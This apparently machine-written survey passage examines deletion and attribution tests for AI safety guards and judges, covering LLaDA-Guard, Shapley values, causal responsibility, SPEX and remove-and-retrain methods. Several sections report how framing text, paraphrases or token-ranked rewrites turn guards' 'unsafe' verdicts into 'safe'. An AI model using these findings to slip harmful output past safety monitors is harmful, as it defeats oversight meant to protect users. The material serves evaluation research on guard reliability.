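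This design should suit deletion tests because the model was trained on text with gaps, but the experiments didn't measure missingness bias. The random masks may also add noise on short texts, such as the 22-word medicine reply, where each mask would hide only about three words.

LLaDA-Guard classifies about as well as the best ordinary guards. Its average F1 was 84.9%, compared with 84.8% for WildGuard. The same network scored lower when it predicted the verdict directly (85% compared with 93% on one set of responses), though it had not been trained for that task.

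The guards differed more in how their scores changed as prompts were revealed from left to right, a tenth at a time. Several ordinary guards jumped from low scores to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score tended to rise more gradually. If a guard's score jumps at a phrase, deleting that phrase will lower the score sharply whether the phrase is harmful or just common in harmful text. But a jump can be correct, because a single word can make advice dangerous, as "twelve" does in "You can take twelve a day".

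The position of the decisive phrase also affected some guards' accuracy. The researchers placed the phrase at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard's accuracy stayed close to its best, but several other guards became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long prompt. With such a guard, deleting harmless filler after a dangerous sentence could raise the harm score, giving the filler a negative drop as if it were a safety warning.

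LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average calibration error over seven benchmarks, at 8.8 points, compared with 9.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of correct verdicts, measured across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. But Qwen3Guard did better on one set of responses (12.0 against 14.2). Good calibration makes a drop in score easier to interpret, but these figures come from intact texts, and Decker and colleagues found that calibration is worse on edited ones.

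### Verdicts that depend on the prompt

Deletions from a reply do little if the guard is really judging the prompt, as Lenin and colleagues' early guard did.

*Safety Reconstructed* measured how much the prompt affects a guard's verdict on a response. It paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The responses stayed the same, so a guard that judges responses should give nearly the same verdicts both times. The table shows how much the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose with the unsafe prompts.

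| Guard | Rise in share flagged (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |

The paper's main text gives a figure of about 30% for WildGuard "and several other" guards, but these detailed results vary much more. They are also net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out.

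ShieldGemma and NemoGuard use separate templates for judging prompts and responses, which probably explains most of their advantage. ShieldGemma's result of zero is less impressive than it looks. If a guard rarely flags anything, its verdict will rarely change, and two of ShieldGemma's three versions perform very poorly at the usual cut-off (F1 below 30% on two of the three response benchmarks).

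The score should depend partly on the prompt, because a reply like "yes, twelve is fine" can't be judged without the question it answers. To check whether the score depends too much on the prompt, a tester can score a plainly safe reply to the same prompt. Suppose a guard gives the full medicine reply 0.96 and gives "Please ask your pharmacist" 0.90. Then even replacing the whole reply with good advice lowers the score by only 0.06, so small drops from deleting single sentences are almost no help in locating the danger.

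### Leave-one-out with LLaDA-Guard

*Safety Reconstructed* includes its own deletion test, which masks one token at a time, recomputes *s*, and ranks the tokens by how far *s* falls. That fall is the leave-one-out drop on the log-odds scale.

To evaluate the ranking, the researchers used it to rewrite unsafe prompts. They masked the highest-ranked tokens and had LLaDA-Guard fill the gaps on the assumption that the text was safe. They repeated this until another guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, accepted the prompt or they reached the limit on replacements. For comparison, they also ranked tokens by attention, using LLaDA-Guard and each of twelve other guards.

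| Method of ranking tokens | Prompts made safe, lowest limit | Prompts made safe, highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, leave-one-out | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |

The comparison between the two LLaDA-Guard methods is the most useful because they differ only in their ranking. Leave-one-out found tokens whose replacement changed the judge's verdict sooner. Success rates varied widely around the average. At the highest limit, they were 99% on one collection of prompts, 55% on another and 17% on the third.

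The result is weaker evidence about harm. All the texts were prompts, and "safe" meant that Qwen3Guard accepted them. One rewrite turned a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world into a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe. The rewrite is certainly safe, but it is a different request, and the infilling model was meant to produce safe text. None of the methods picked tokens at random, so it is also unclear how much of the success came from the ranking and how much from the infills.

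### Scores close to 1

Many guards give clearly harmful texts scores very close to 1, which makes drops hard to see. Suppose the score falls from 0.9999 to 0.998 when a sentence is missing. The drop in probability is 0.0019, which most testers would ignore. On the log-odds scale, the calculation is

ln(0.9999/0.0001) − ln(0.998/0.002) = 9.21 − 6.21 = 3.00

From a starting score of 0.95, a fall of 3.00 in log-odds would lower the score to about 0.49, and the guard would no longer flag the reply at a cut-off of 0.5. The sentence may therefore have a large effect on the guard's calculation even though removing it barely changes the probability.

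Log-odds also have problems when scores are close to 0 or 1. If a guard reports three decimals, 0.998 can stand for anything from 0.9975 to 0.9985, a range of about 0.5 in log-odds. A reported 1.000 has no finite log-odds. Tiny differences between extreme scores may also reflect overconfidence more than evidence. It is safer to take the logits directly from the guard where possible, and to report the drop in both probability and log-odds.

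Switching scales doesn't help when the remaining text keeps the score high. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) limit responses to 128 tokens because, they argue, any harmful passage within that limit saturates the moderation score. If a response contains two such passages, deleting one can leave the score unchanged on either scale.

### Apologies, tone and wording

A deletion also changes a reply's tone and length, and some scorers respond to these. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 language-model judges pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Most of the others tended to choose it too, but Command R clearly preferred the version without the apology.

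Length mattered much less. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened one model's replies without changing their meaning, the model's win rate changed by less than 2.5 points under every judge. A tester therefore has more reason to worry about deleting "I'm sorry" than about shortening the text.

Newer judges vary widely in how much framing affects their verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed framing text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies and ran eight safety judges on the results. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but the most effective framing changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A different framing changed 12.3% for Llama Guard 4, while the verdicts of another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed by more than its own random variation. Framing that added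 only tone and no new claim changed about 2% of verdicts on the two most sensitive judges.

This experiment is a deletion test in reverse. Deleting the framing would restore the "unsafe" verdict, so the framing would get a strongly negative drop even though the harmful text never changed. Better instructions can reduce the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%.

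Guards can also react to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that one guard gave one polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 and another 0.41. They also paraphrased model responses and tested six guards. Of the responses a guard confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Of those it confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. This asymmetry complicates deletion tests, which start from responses rated unsafe and look for edits that lower the harm score.

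These rates probably overstate the effect of a single edit, since each response had several paraphrases and a change on any one of them counted. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a much smaller effect for guards that monitor AI agents, where rewording English instructions changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than a placebo edit did. The two studies used different guards, texts and measures, so a tester can't assume either result applies to their own scorer. Paraphrasing a few replies would show how much its score moves when the meaning stays the same.

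*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they broadly follow their built-in standard of safety, even when the instructions define safety differently. For example, a pharmacy might forbid its chatbot to give any dose and instruct the judge to apply that policy. If the judge still rates "take no more than four" as safe, deleting that sentence won't lower the harm score, even though the sentence breaks the policy.

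### How large a drop has to be

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same text. Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most likely next token, reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on comparisons of answer quality. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run. On items where the main judge's verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. For safety judges, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that up to 5.7% of verdicts changed between identical runs.

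The suspected cause of varying scores for the same text is that servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. This matters most when the scorer's two possible answers are almost equally likely, which can happen when a deletion turns a clearly harmful reply into a borderline one. The edited text may therefore need to be scored more times than the original. When Zhou and colleagues scored the same replies three times with GPT-4o-mini, the scores varied for 0.5% of the original replies and 10.0% of those with the most effective framing.

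To set a threshold, the tester scores the full reply and the edited reply several times each. Suppose a judge gives these scores (invented):

| Text | Five scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0.90, 0.94, 0.88, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00050 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.87, 0.91, 0.84, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00075 |

The drop is 0.03. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from random variation, is

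√(0.00050/5 + 0.00075/5) = 0.016

The drop is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be noise. With 20 runs of each text and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.008, and a drop of 0.03 would be hard to dismiss as noise. Extra runs of the full reply are especially useful because every drop is measured from its mean. If that mean is 0.02 too high, every sentence looks 0.02 more important than it is.

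Judges that return only "safe" or "unsafe" need more repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used deliberately close comparisons of answer quality. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time. A guard that calculates its score from its next-word probabilities usually varies far less, so a few repeats may be enough to confirm that it is stable.

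Long replies need a stricter threshold. If 5% of meaningless drops pass the test, a reply with 40 harmless sentences will have two wrongly marked as important, on average. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) recommends comparing every change with an unchanged repeat, after finding that a rerun altered 21.2% of a judge's individual outcomes while the overall score moved by only about a point. For a deletion test, this means scoring unchanged replies in two batches, subtracting one batch's mean from the other's, and seeing how large these false drops get. A threshold that 99% of them stay below is a reasonable start. The test still needs a control in which a harmless sentence is deleted, because an unchanged repeat can't show how the gap left by a deletion affects the score.

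Repeated scoring removes only random error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge consistently scored too high or too low, so more runs made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Likewise, repeating the test on the classifiers that Balkır and colleagues studied would have kept singling out the word "Muslims".

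## Harm carried by several segments together

Deleting either dose sentence from the medicine reply lowers the score by only 0.01 or 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.91, from 0.96 to 0.05. This is an example of redundancy, where two or more segments are each enough to make the output harmful, so deleting only one changes little.

Redundancy is probably common, since chatbots often make a point and then repeat it in a summary. It could also have affected the dialogue labels of Subramanian and colleagues, who replaced one turn or span at a time. If a user made the same harmful request in two turns, replacing only one of them might not have lowered the score enough for that turn to be labeled.

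### Sharing the drop between segments

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, originally a way to divide a payoff among people who earned it together. The tester removes the two dose sentences from the reply, puts them back one at a time, and records how much each one raises the score. Whichever sentence goes back first produces nearly all of the increase, so the tester tries both orders and averages the results for each sentence.

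| Order | Sentence 2 adds | Sentence 3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 first | 0.94 − 0.05 = 0.89 | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 |
| Sentence 3 first | 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The two values add up to 0.91, the whole joint drop. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general formula for *n* segments:

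φ(*i*) = Σ [*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)] / (*n* · C(*n* − 1, *t*))

Here *v*(*T*) is the score when only the segments in the set *T* are present, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out segment *i*. *t* is the number of segments in *T*, and C(*n* − 1, *t*) is the number of such sets with *t* segments. SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

Suppose a different reply splits the dangerous dose between two sentences: "Take three tablets each time" and "Do this every two hours". Three tablets taken once is within the limit of 4, and the second sentence is hardly advice unless the reader knows what "this" refers to. Following both means taking 36 tablets a day. The table compares the two replies, with invented scores for the new one.

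| | Repeated dose | Split dose |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score with the first only | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Score with the second only | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Score with both | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Leave-one-out drops | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 and 0.46 | 0.45 and 0.43 |
| Interaction | −0.88 | +0.80 |

In the split-dose reply, deleting one sentence at a time produces score drops that are too large. Each drop includes the whole joint effect of the two sentences, so the drops add up to 1.68, although the sentences together raise the score by only 0.88.

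The Shapley values are nearly the same for both replies, yet a developer would have to edit the replies differently. Cutting one sentence is enough to bring the split-dose score down to 0.10 or less, but it leaves the repeated-dose reply as dangerous as before. The interaction term shows the difference:

interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first) − *v*(second) + *v*(neither)

For the repeated dose, this is 0.96 − 0.94 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.88, and for the split dose, it is 0.93 − 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.05 = +0.80. A negative value means the sentences overlap, a positive value means they depend on each other, and zero means their separate effects add up.

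The leave-one-out drops differ between the replies too, but two harmless sentences would also give drops near zero. Reporting both the drops and the Shapley values avoids this problem. With two segments, each drop equals the segment's Shapley value plus half the interaction, so readers can calculate the interaction from the drop and the Shapley value.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the log-odds are −2 with neither of two sentences, 2 with either one and 6 with both. Each sentence adds 4, so the interaction is zero. As probabilities, the same scores are 0.12 with neither, 0.88 with either one and 0.998 with both. The interaction is then −0.64, because one sentence already brings the score close to its maximum. The log-odds suggest that each sentence is separate evidence of harm, while the probabilities show that deleting only one won't get the reply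 past the guard. In the two medicine replies, the interaction has the same sign on both scales.

An interaction also has more random error than a drop. It is calculated from four scores rather than two, so if all the scores are equally noisy, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

### Searching for a set to delete

Leave-one-out takes 41 runs of the scorer on a 40-sentence reply. Deleting every pair as well takes another 780 runs, which is practical with a small guard model, but it can still miss harm repeated across more than two sentences. If a reply gives the dangerous dose three times, for example, the score stays high after any two deletions. Testing every possible combination of deletions would take about 1.1 trillion runs.

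An approach that takes less computation is to keep deleting segments until the verdict changes. The tester removes the segment whose deletion lowers the score most, measures the drops again on what is left, and repeats. In the medicine reply, the tester deletes sentence 3 first, which lowers the score by only 0.02. Deleting sentence 2 then lowers it by another 0.89. By that point the search has taken eight runs.

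An early drop of 0.02 in the score could easily be noise, so the search may delete harmless segments. The tester should put each deleted segment back in turn. If the score stays low, that segment didn't need to be deleted.

### The but-for test and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers call the leave-one-out test the but-for test. Under it, a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. It fails when causes are redundant. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so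 neither was a cause under the but-for test.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm, the law universally holds both liable. When both acts were necessary, as with the split dose, each person is commonly liable for the full harm. Legal responsibility can thus add up to more than the total, as the leave-one-out drops of 0.85 and 0.83 do.

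Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that covers the fire example. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances. Without the lightning, the fire would depend on the match, so the match counts as a cause. The definition also restricts which changes are allowed.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number:

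degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter has 1/6.

The outcome considered for the medicine reply is that the guard flags it at a cut-off of 0.5. Sentence 2 becomes decisive after one other change, deleting sentence 3, so its responsibility is 1/2. Sentence 3 also has a responsibility of 1/2. In the split-dose reply, each sentence is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. The degree of responsibility therefore distinguishes the two replies, which the Shapley values could not.

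Responsibility needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it depends on the cut-off, and Chockler and Halpern prove that computing it exactly is very hard in general. It also depends on how the tester divides the text. Halpern gives the example of two voters who support the same candidate, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. If neither can split their votes, the larger voter has responsibility 1 and the smaller has 0. If they can, the smaller voter's responsibility rises to 1/2, because the larger could split 4 to 4 and leave the smaller one decisive. Similarly, a sentence might have no responsibility next to a long dangerous paragraph but gain some once the tester divides the paragraph into sentences.

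A guard that checks a reply as the model writes it may stop the medicine reply at sentence 2, before the model has written sentence 3, which would also have triggered the guard. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Intuitively, only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but the definition gives that answer only if the model of the situation includes which rock hit. For the guard, the equivalent is a log of the token at which it raised the flag, since the final verdict alone doesn't show which sentence triggered it.

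### What scores that sum to a total cannot guarantee

The Shapley values hid the difference between the two replies because each value averages over situations that call for different edits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a baseline, a reference set of inputs.
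- **Linear:** if the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem applies when someone wants to know how a small change in one feature affects the output, for example whether the output rises or falls. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which is true for ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

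Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution score. To build a model with a chosen pair, let it follow the chosen behaviour near the input, then bend it further away until the score comes out right. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore get exactly the same score as one whose output falls. It follows that any rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the score alone must satisfy

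specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the rule is guaranteed to flag, and specificity is the share of other cases it is guaranteed not to flag. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on these scores can guarantee a better tradeoff.

This is a worst-case result about all the models in a class, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attribution scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that depend only on the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but were no better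 than chance on images.

The theorem doesn't directly cover deletion tests, because a segment is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would carry over to inputs with more than a few distinct values, which might include a gap with many possible infills. The medicine replies still show the same weakness, since a Shapley value of 0.45 goes with a drop of 0.01 in one reply and 0.85 in the other. A segment with a Shapley value of zero may also affect the score, raising it in some combinations and lowering it in others.

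*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the model and stable. Two sentences that repeat the same dose are a similar case, so scores of 0.46 for sentence 3 and 0.45 for sentence 2 give little reason to rank sentence 3 higher.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many queries. In one of their examples, checking for sensitivity to ten continuous features takes about 20,000. Testing deletions often takes only a few. To find out whether the guard would pass the reply without sentences 2 and 3, a tester can delete both and run the guard once.

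### Finding interactions among many segments

Direct queries work when the tester already knows which group of segments to try. In a long conversation or a word-by-word test, there are far too many groups to try them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the important groups without trying every one. It assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few groups have much effect and that those groups are small.

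The method starts from the fact that the output under any pattern of masks equals a sum with one term for every possible group of segments:

*f*(*m*) = Σ (−1)<sup>⟨*m*, *k*⟩</sup> *F*(*k*)

The pattern *m* is a list of ones and zeros that records whether each segment is masked. The list *k* marks the members of one group, and *F*(*k*) is the group's weight. The symbol ⟨*m*, *k*⟩ counts the members that have a one in *m*, so changing the state of one member flips the sign of the group's term. This is a Fourier transform, which is also used to split a sound into pure tones.

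With *n* segments there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> weights, too many to compute. SPEX chooses its masks so that the weights fall into a few hundred bins, each holding the sum of many weights. If only a few weights are large, most of them land in a bin where all the other weights are close to zero. To find which group of segments a large weight belongs to, SPEX runs the model again with some segments switched in every mask. Each switch flips the weight's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which segments are in the group. After enough switches, the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, which is also used to recover messages from noisy signals.

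For 100 segments, this takes about 20,000 runs, whereas testing just the groups of five would take 75 million. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions about passages, HotpotQA and DROP. They masked words or sentences in the input and recorded either a classifier's output or how likely the model was to give its original answer. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effect of new masks up to about 20% better than methods that give each segment one number.

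The signs of the interactions also made sense. When a model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found positive interactions between the parts of the picture showing the dog and those showing the ball, because the answer depended on both. It found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, any of which helped to identify it.

On a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three exactly matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary. That is encouraging, but these annotations only list the necessary sentences and don't show how they work together. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) criticize SPEX, which Yu helped invent, partly for relying on such annotations.

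The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold by adding a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three segments matters, the pairs and single segments inside it usually matter too. They checked this on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they left out one member at a time from the most important groups, over 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the most important.

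ProxySPEX masks random combinations of segments, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the trees' predictions. On the three text datasets and a collection of captioned images, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of masks roughly 15% to 25% better than a method without interactions.

The split-dose reply fits the hierarchy assumption. Each sentence does little alone, but its average effect over versions with and without the other is to raise the score by 0.45 or 0.43. The assumption fails when effects cancel. "None of that is true" makes a reply safer after "twelve a day is fine" and more dangerous after "never take more than four", so its average effect over both contexts could be close to zero. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do worse when the interactions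 are sparse but not hierarchical.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) adds some support for sparsity, finding that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

Thies and colleagues later introduced ProxySHAP, which also starts from decision trees but can then estimate and correct their remaining error. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX. The correction works well for single segments but can worsen estimates for larger groups, so the researchers recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 segments.

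None of these experiments measured how harmful a reply was. In principle, a tester could replace the classifier's output with a guard's log-odds. But random masks remove about half of the segments on average, which leaves much stranger text than a single deletion does, so missingness bias could distort the interactions. The methods also don't always save runs. For a reply of 40 sentences, the budgets in the ProxySPEX experiments would be about 430 to 1,700 runs, while testing every sentence and every pair takes 821. SPEX and its successors make more sense for long conversations, or for groups of three or more segments.

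### Harm with no location

Some replies are harmful even though no single sentence in them is. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take twelve tablets of a painkiller a day, and the model replies that the drug is one of the most widely used painkillers, that doctors have recommended it for decades, and that most people who take it have no side effects. Every sentence could be true, yet together they suggest that the dose is safe. If one sentence is deleted, the others still give that impression, so each deletion lowers the harm score only slightly.

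Omissions are harder still, because a deletion test can't remove text that isn't there. Suppose people with liver disease should take no more than two tablets of a medicine a day. A user mentions having the disease and asks for the dose, and the reply is "You can take four a day. Store it dry." A good scorer might give this reply a harm score of 0.80. Deleting the first sentence lowers the score to 0.05, since the reply no longer recommends a dose. The test therefore attributes the harm to a sentence that is correct for most people, when the fault is the missing warning.

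The natural test for an omission is to add text:

effect of the omission = *s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *y* with the warning)

If adding "With liver disease, take no more than two" lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.10, the effect is 0.70. But the tester has to think of the warning first, and many other additions, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, would also lower the score, so the absence of each one passes the but-for test.

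Halpern illustrates the same difficulty with a hospital that has 100 doctors. The doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, and the patient stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have given the treatment, so the illness depended on their inaction too. Halpern singles out the assigned doctor by adding a ranking of what is normal, because doctors typically treat their own patients and not other doctors' patients. Similarly, the law usually imposes liability for an omission only on someone who had a duty to act. For a chatbot, the standard has to come from a policy or from medical guidance on which warnings a reply needs. A scorer's output cannot supply that standard, although a scorer trained on such a policy may reflect it.

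One omission can also mask the effect of another. If a reply needs both a lower dose limit and a warning about alcohol, adding only one may leave it dangerous and barely change the score, so the tester has to add both. Courts treat two such omissions differently from two fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two omissions would each have been enough to cause the harm, the law mostly holds neither person liable.

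An added warning may also lower the score through its tone alone, as the framing text did for some of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested. A simple control is to add a true but irrelevant warning instead, such as "Keep the tablets out of direct sunlight". If this lowers the score almost as much as the original warning did, the scorer is responding to the presence of a warning rather than its content.

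## Removing segments and retraining the scorer

All the tests so far use a scorer trained on unedited text to score edited text. A tester can also train a new scorer on edited text. If the new scorer still classifies the edited texts correctly, the deleted parts contained no necessary information that was missing from the remaining text.

### Remove, retrain and compare with chance

The best-known version of this idea is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to compare methods that rank the pixels of a picture by importance. It has five steps:

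1. Train a classifier on the original pictures.
2. Use one of the methods to rank the pixels of every picture, in both the training data and the test data.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test pictures edited in the same way.
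5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with randomly chosen pixels.

A good method should find pixels whose removal costs more accuracy than random removal does:

margin = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels

As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the fall came from the pictures' unfamiliar look rather than from missing information.

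Three popular ranking methods, including Integrated Gradients, had negative margins on all three photo collections, so they did worse than chance. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both combine importance estimates from 15 noisy copies of each picture.

Hooker and colleagues also tried artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

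*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of importance scores because it controls for distribution shift, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. Other researchers have found several ways it can fail.

### A new classifier can use different evidence

Retraining creates a different classifier from the one that produced the importance scores, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original classifier relies on only one of two equally good clues. A ranking that correctly puts that clue first will still get a poor result, because the retrained classifier can use the other.

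*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves "liked", which still shows that the review is positive. The paper's remedy, Recursive ROAR, ranks the words again after each round. Once "great" is gone, the retrained classifier has to rely on "liked". A good importance measure should now rank "liked" first, and the next round removes it. This resembles the search that deletes one segment at a time and measures the drops again, except that the scorer is also retrained.

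Madsen and colleagues tested four importance methods on eight text datasets. For one dataset, the classifier had to detect diabetes from hospital records about 2,200 tokens long. These records repeat a lot, and ranking tokens by gradient (how sensitive the output is to each token) beat random removal only in the recursive version of the test.

They summarize each result as a ratio of two areas on a graph of accuracy against the share of tokens masked:

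faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

For the language model RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 35.1% on film reviews and gradients scored 25.4%. On the reasoning task bAbI-3, Integrated Gradients scored −27.9%, well below chance, and gradients scored 34.0%. A tester therefore can't choose a method on one task and assume it will work on another.

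Ranking the tokens again after each round still misses some redundancy, because each round masks 10% of the tokens at once. On the diabetes records, the first round masked about 51 tokens and lowered RoBERTa's score to 65%. Masking one token per round lowered it to 55% after ten tokens, but retraining after every token takes too much computation for long texts.

Retraining produces a different model from the original. Madsen and colleagues say that Recursive ROAR evaluates a type of model on a task, not a particular trained model. But an auditor usually wants to know about the particular guard that a company has deployed.

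### Gaps that give away the label

The removal itself can also reveal the correct label to the new classifier. Testers usually rank words by how much they support that label. In a negative review, "bad" supports the label, so the tester masks it. In a positive review that calls a film "not bad at all", "bad" counts against the label, so it stays. "Bad" then appears mainly in positive reviews, and the retrained classifier can learn to associate it with praise. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of this on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly as they masked more of the text.

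Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the "Sign issue" and prove that it can occur whenever two classes share features. They suggest either ranking features by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, or keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest. In the version that needs the least compute, the tester keeps the top-ranked features and retrains only the classifier's final layer, on a tenth of the data. This runs about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original model intact.

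The evidence that these versions work better is mixed. Integrated Gradients performed best on all three small image datasets, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. But this agreement doesn't prove that the test is right, and Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on one of their two large networks. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and found that this barely separated good methods from bad ones.

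Even the shape of the gaps can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let *C* be the correct label, *M* the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and *x*′ the edited picture. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

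The left side is what the edited picture reveals about the label, which limits the accuracy of the retrained classifier. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the edited picture.

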